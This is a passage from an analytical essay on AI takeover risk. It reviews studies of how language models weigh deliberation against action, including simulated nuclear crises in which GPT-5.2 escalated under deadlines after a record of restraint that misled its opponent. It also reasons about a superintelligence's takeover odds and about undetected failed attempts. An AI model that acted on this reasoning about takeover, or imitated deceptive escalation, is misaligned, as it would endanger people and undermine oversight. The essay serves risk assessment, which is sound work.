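Coups offer a better parallel for what happens after a failure. *The Coup Trap* (Brosio, 2025) describes a well-established pattern in which countries with a history of coups are much more likely to have further ones. Defeating one group of plotters evidently doesn't stop others from trying, although poverty and weak institutions may explain much of the pattern. But Timoneda et al. find that rulers who survive a coup attempt often use the opportunity to concentrate power, which can make them harder to remove.

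Those rulers know that someone has tried to overthrow them. Powell and Thyne count only visible attempts and leave out plots and rumours, so officers who quietly gave up a plan and tried again years later aren't counted among the failures. The failures an AI could most easily survive would also be missing from the record, because they wouldn't be visible.

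## How present AI systems balance thinking and acting

Language models have to decide when to stop thinking and act, and researchers can record these decisions. The records can show whether more capable systems tend to overthink ordinary tasks or act too soon, but not what a superintelligence with a catastrophic goal would do. The models in these studies were fixing software, choosing chemicals or playing games, and failure had little or no consequence for them.

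The results are mixed, but they don't fit a pattern in which the most capable models are the slowest to commit. That pattern should already be visible if deliberation grows with intelligence until it crowds out action, which is one idea behind the prediction of paralysis.

### Overthinking in software repair

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on fixing real software bugs. A model can read files, run tests and look at the results, or it can reason about what would probably happen if it did. The paper defines overthinking as relying too heavily on one's own reasoning and failing to seek or use the feedback one needs.

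The researchers saw overthinking take three forms. In what they call analysis paralysis, a model kept elaborating its plans for future steps but made little progress on the current problem. Other models issued a series of dependent commands all at once, without checking whether each one had worked. Others stopped early because they had predicted the outcome and didn't check it. The last two are closer to acting too soon than to thinking too long, so a model with a high overthinking score wasn't necessarily slow to act.

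Cuadron and colleagues had another language model read the record of each attempt and score it from 0 to 10, without information on whether the fix had worked. Its scores agreed well with those of four human experts on a sample of 20 attempts. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before they answer, averaged 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the other models. For each additional point in the score, the share of bugs fixed was about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among the others.

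These figures compare different models, so they don't show that overthinking caused the failures. Smaller models tended to overthink more, but they are also worse at fixing bugs for other reasons. Cuadron and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to understand the feedback and rely on their own reasoning instead. If so, overthinking is partly a symptom of weakness, and we should expect less of it from a superintelligence. The full-sized version of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, overthought about as much as a DeepSeek model of the same size without reasoning training.

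Thinking for longer didn't make the problem worse either. OpenAI's o1 scored 2.4 when set to reason at length and 2.8 when set to reason briefly. It also fixed more bugs at the longer setting, but at a much higher price:

| How o1 worked | Bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, brief reasoning | 21.0% | $400 |
| Two attempts, brief reasoning, keeping the one with less overthinking | 27.3% | $800 |
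| Three attempts, brief reasoning, keeping the one with least overthinking | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One attempt, long reasoning | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Three quick attempts did about as well as one careful attempt and cost less. This is a small-scale example of the argument from retries. Retrying worked because a failed attempt did no harm beyond its cost, and because Cuadron and colleagues had a reasonable way to choose between the results.

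The tools a model has also matter. When o1 could call software tools through a built-in feature, it fixed 47.7% of the bugs instead of 29.1%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to about 1. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the feature explains all of the improvement, because the feature helped much less on a different test. Still, the result suggests that a model may plan too much partly because acting is awkward for it.

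The study tested models from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, and current models are far more capable. Some evidence suggests that this extra ability hasn't come from longer deliberation. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well an AI can operate a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These times come from simulations and include more than thinking, so they don't directly measure overthinking. But a model that was becoming more prone to overthinking would be unlikely to score higher in about half the time.

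### Committing too soon

Several studies from 2026 found the opposite fault. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 50 arithmetic questions and had it pass each one to one of two partners. One partner answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model wasn't told which partner was better, but it had access to their results so far. A sensible approach is to try both for a while, then rely increasingly on the one with the better record.

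Choi and colleagues ran the test 30 times. Qwen2.5-7B (a small Chinese model), GPT-4 and GPT-5 typically settled on one partner within the first few rounds and stayed with it to the end. In many runs they chose the worse partner.

A model can learn very little about partners this similar from a few rounds. If it tried each of them once and then kept whichever did better, tossing a coin after a tie, it would settle on the worse partner 45% of the time. This mistake would matter little, since the worse partner averages 25 correct answers over 50 rounds and the better one 30. Even after all 50 rounds, a model couldn't be sure which partner was better. If it divided the questions equally between them, the worse partner would do at least as well as the better one more than a quarter of the time. The models' error was to stop comparing the partners after so few rounds.

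Telling models to explore didn't solve the problem. In a harder version of the task, Choi and colleagues instructed models to balance trying unfamiliar partners against using proven ones, but they often did worse than if they had chosen at random. They did better when a statistical rule chose for them and gave extra credit to partners with little data.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found a similar weakness in work that scientists might want to delegate to AI. They had five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best candidate in seven datasets on proteins, chemical reactions, catalysts and other materials. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a small batch of experiments and then saw the results. In the largest dataset it could test only 100 of about 159,000 proteins, so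 its choices mattered a great deal.

The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning, but they mostly proposed candidates that closely resembled ones they had already tested. How strongly a model expressed an intention to explore was unrelated to how unusual its choices were, and only weakly related to how much new ground they covered. Models that reasoned before choosing stayed even closer to their earlier choices than models that didn't. Explicitly telling models to explore made no difference.

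Akke and colleagues think the models were trying to explore but couldn't tell which experiments would be informative, because earlier results dominated their reasoning. To test this, they hid those results and gave the models access to them only through a statistical tool. The models then explored much more widely, and their choices matched their stated intentions better. Their scores didn't consistently improve, since some of the datasets seem to reward a more local search.

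A much more capable AI with the same habit could overestimate how thorough it had been. It might write that it had examined every way its plan could fail, when it had only examined variations on failures it already knew about. It would seem to be deliberating carefully, even to itself, but would still go ahead with a badly tested plan.

Different models err in different directions. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had five models play a grid game in which they had to collect three pieces of a key and leave by a door. A model could see only nearby squares, and sometimes saw them wrongly, but it could use energy to look further or to reveal hidden squares. Some models clung to an early guess about the game's hidden rules. Others used too little or too much energy gathering information.

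GPT-5.2's longer searches went with more wins on the smallest board but not on the largest. On the smallest board, it won 48% of its games, while the smaller GPT-5 mini won 34%. On the largest, GPT-5.2 took about twice as many steps in the games it won (85 against 42) and won slightly less often (26% against 30%), though with 50 games on each board, that difference amounts to two games. Longer searches on the largest board left more time for the model to run into hazards and for the rules to change.

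### Weighing the cost of another check

A model that balanced thinking and acting well would do some metareasoning, comparing what another check might reveal with what would be lost by making it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests whether models can do this with a game in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The model can pick a box straight away or check one first, but each check shrinks the prize by a known fraction. If a check shrinks it by 20%, the model should pick a box as soon as it is more than 80% sure the prize is there, and otherwise check the most likely box.

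Qwen3-8B, another small model, followed the best possible strategy in 94% of games when Ding and colleagues gave it each box's probability and let it reason before acting. That share fell to 23% without the probabilities, and to 20% with the probabilities but no reasoning. Even a small model can therefore work out when to stop checking if it is given the probabilities and can reason before acting.

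Real tasks rarely come with known probabilities, and models are bad at estimating them. On questions about obscure facts, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues cut the gap to about 3 points by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy on other questions and correcting for the difference.

In another experiment, the model had to write code to read a data file without knowing the file's format. It could test its assumptions about the format one by one, or just run the code and see whether it worked. When it had no estimates of how likely each format was, it always tested something first, whether the penalty for running code was small or large. It still did this after training that rewarded it for avoiding unnecessary steps. When it had estimates, it sometimes ran the code straight away, but less often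 when the penalty was large.

The estimates raised the average reward after training only slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268, where 1 would mean a correct answer with no wasted steps. Always testing first is inflexible, but it is evidently a decent rule for this task, so a model loses little by following it every time.

An AI considering a takeover would face a similar difficulty. A superintelligence would easily calculate its break-even odds, but it would also need to know whether its plan really had a 90% chance of success or only 60%. Ding and colleagues could correct their model's confidence because they had many earlier answers to compare it with. An AI would have no record of past takeovers to check its estimate against. Barkan and colleagues found that language models overrate their chances on ordinary tasks, which gives some reason to think that an uncorrected estimate would be too high.

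### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

In theory, an agent will accept worse odds when it is about to lose its opportunity. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence of how language models respond to this pressure. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Nine of the games had no stated deadline, and the other 12 had one.

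Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne gave each action a number. Returning to the starting position counts as 0, nuclear threats and displays begin at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and all-out nuclear war is 1,000.

When GPT-5.2 had a deadline, the median of the highest level it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Against other opponents, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

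Claude's escalation typically peaked at about 850 with or without a deadline. But it won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and only two of six when there was one. Without a deadline, it could escalate a lot against GPT-5.2 without provoking much of a response. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

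In another game, about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and its opponent Gemini came to predict that GPT-5.2 wouldn't carry out its threats. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a broad campaign of nuclear strikes. The simulation sometimes made an action more extreme by accident, and here it turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. This looks a little like Bostrom's treacherous turn, because GPT-5.2's record of restraint misled Gemini at the decisive moment. But Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had been building up to a surprise or changed its behaviour because time was running out.

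The change makes sense if GPT-5.2 was comparing its options. A side that is losing when the deadline arrives has lost for good, so a dangerous strike may be its best remaining choice. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was often losing too, but slowly, and it never reached a turn when it had to act or accept defeat. In one game against itself, one side lost territory over 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats. In these longer games, GPT-5.2 sometimes described its own mistakes accurately and then repeated them, which Payne calls paralysis.

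Payne also suggests that GPT-5.2 may have held back because safety training taught it to avoid escalation, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. In that case, the restraint came from what Carlsmith calls an inhibition rather than from overthinking, and the deadline outweighed it. Some reluctance remained even then. GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets and never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which only Gemini did.

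None of the models made even a symbolic concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the 30 actions were concessions of some kind. A leader who would accept a modest loss can settle when time runs short, but these models behaved as if they could only escalate or lose. A losing model that was willing to settle would have had less reason to gamble as the deadline approached.

The games are weaker evidence about deadlines than the large changes suggest. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so the games with time limits also had different stories. Some were about fear of a first strike or the fall of a regime, either of which could provoke escalation without a deadline. There were also few games, and a language model playing a fictional leader may imitate the Cold War strategists it has read about. Running the same crisis many times with and without a time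 limit would be a much better test.

Even so, the results give developers a reason not to rely on how a model behaves when it has plenty of time. Payne recommends testing models under different time pressures. The most useful tests for assessing takeover risk would be those where the model expects a permanent loss unless it acts soon.

### Learning from repeated attempts

An agent that commits too soon can still do well if it can try again and learn from the failure. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested this in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) using Earthborne Rangers, an obscure and complicated card-based game. Models played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times and could take notes. They were told that only the last fifth of the games would count, so they could fail in the earlier games without hurting their score.

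Leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly improved. An experienced human player achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, and the models stayed far below that throughout, partly because they barely experimented. Before each game the player builds a deck of cards, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Epoch AI grouped the possible decks into 32 types. Each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and some used the same type every time.

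If anything, newer models experimented less. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the more recent Opus 4.8. The newer models scored higher, but only because they started out better.

Retries help a model much less when it builds nearly the same deck 20 times, because whatever made one attempt fail will probably make the others fail too. Detailed advice from an experienced player helped somewhat, adding between 2 and 3.5 objectives per game at first, and more after Epoch AI made the instructions more specific. This suggests that the models had trouble both finding their mistakes and acting on advice about how to fix them.

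This weakness may not last. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an AI can explore and solve unfamiliar environments. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. He calls this a substantial leap in how efficiently a model learns to explore. Epoch AI's board-game results predate that model, so they may already understate what the best systems can do. But ordinary work may still be harder for the newest models than a test like ARC-AGI-3 suggests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.
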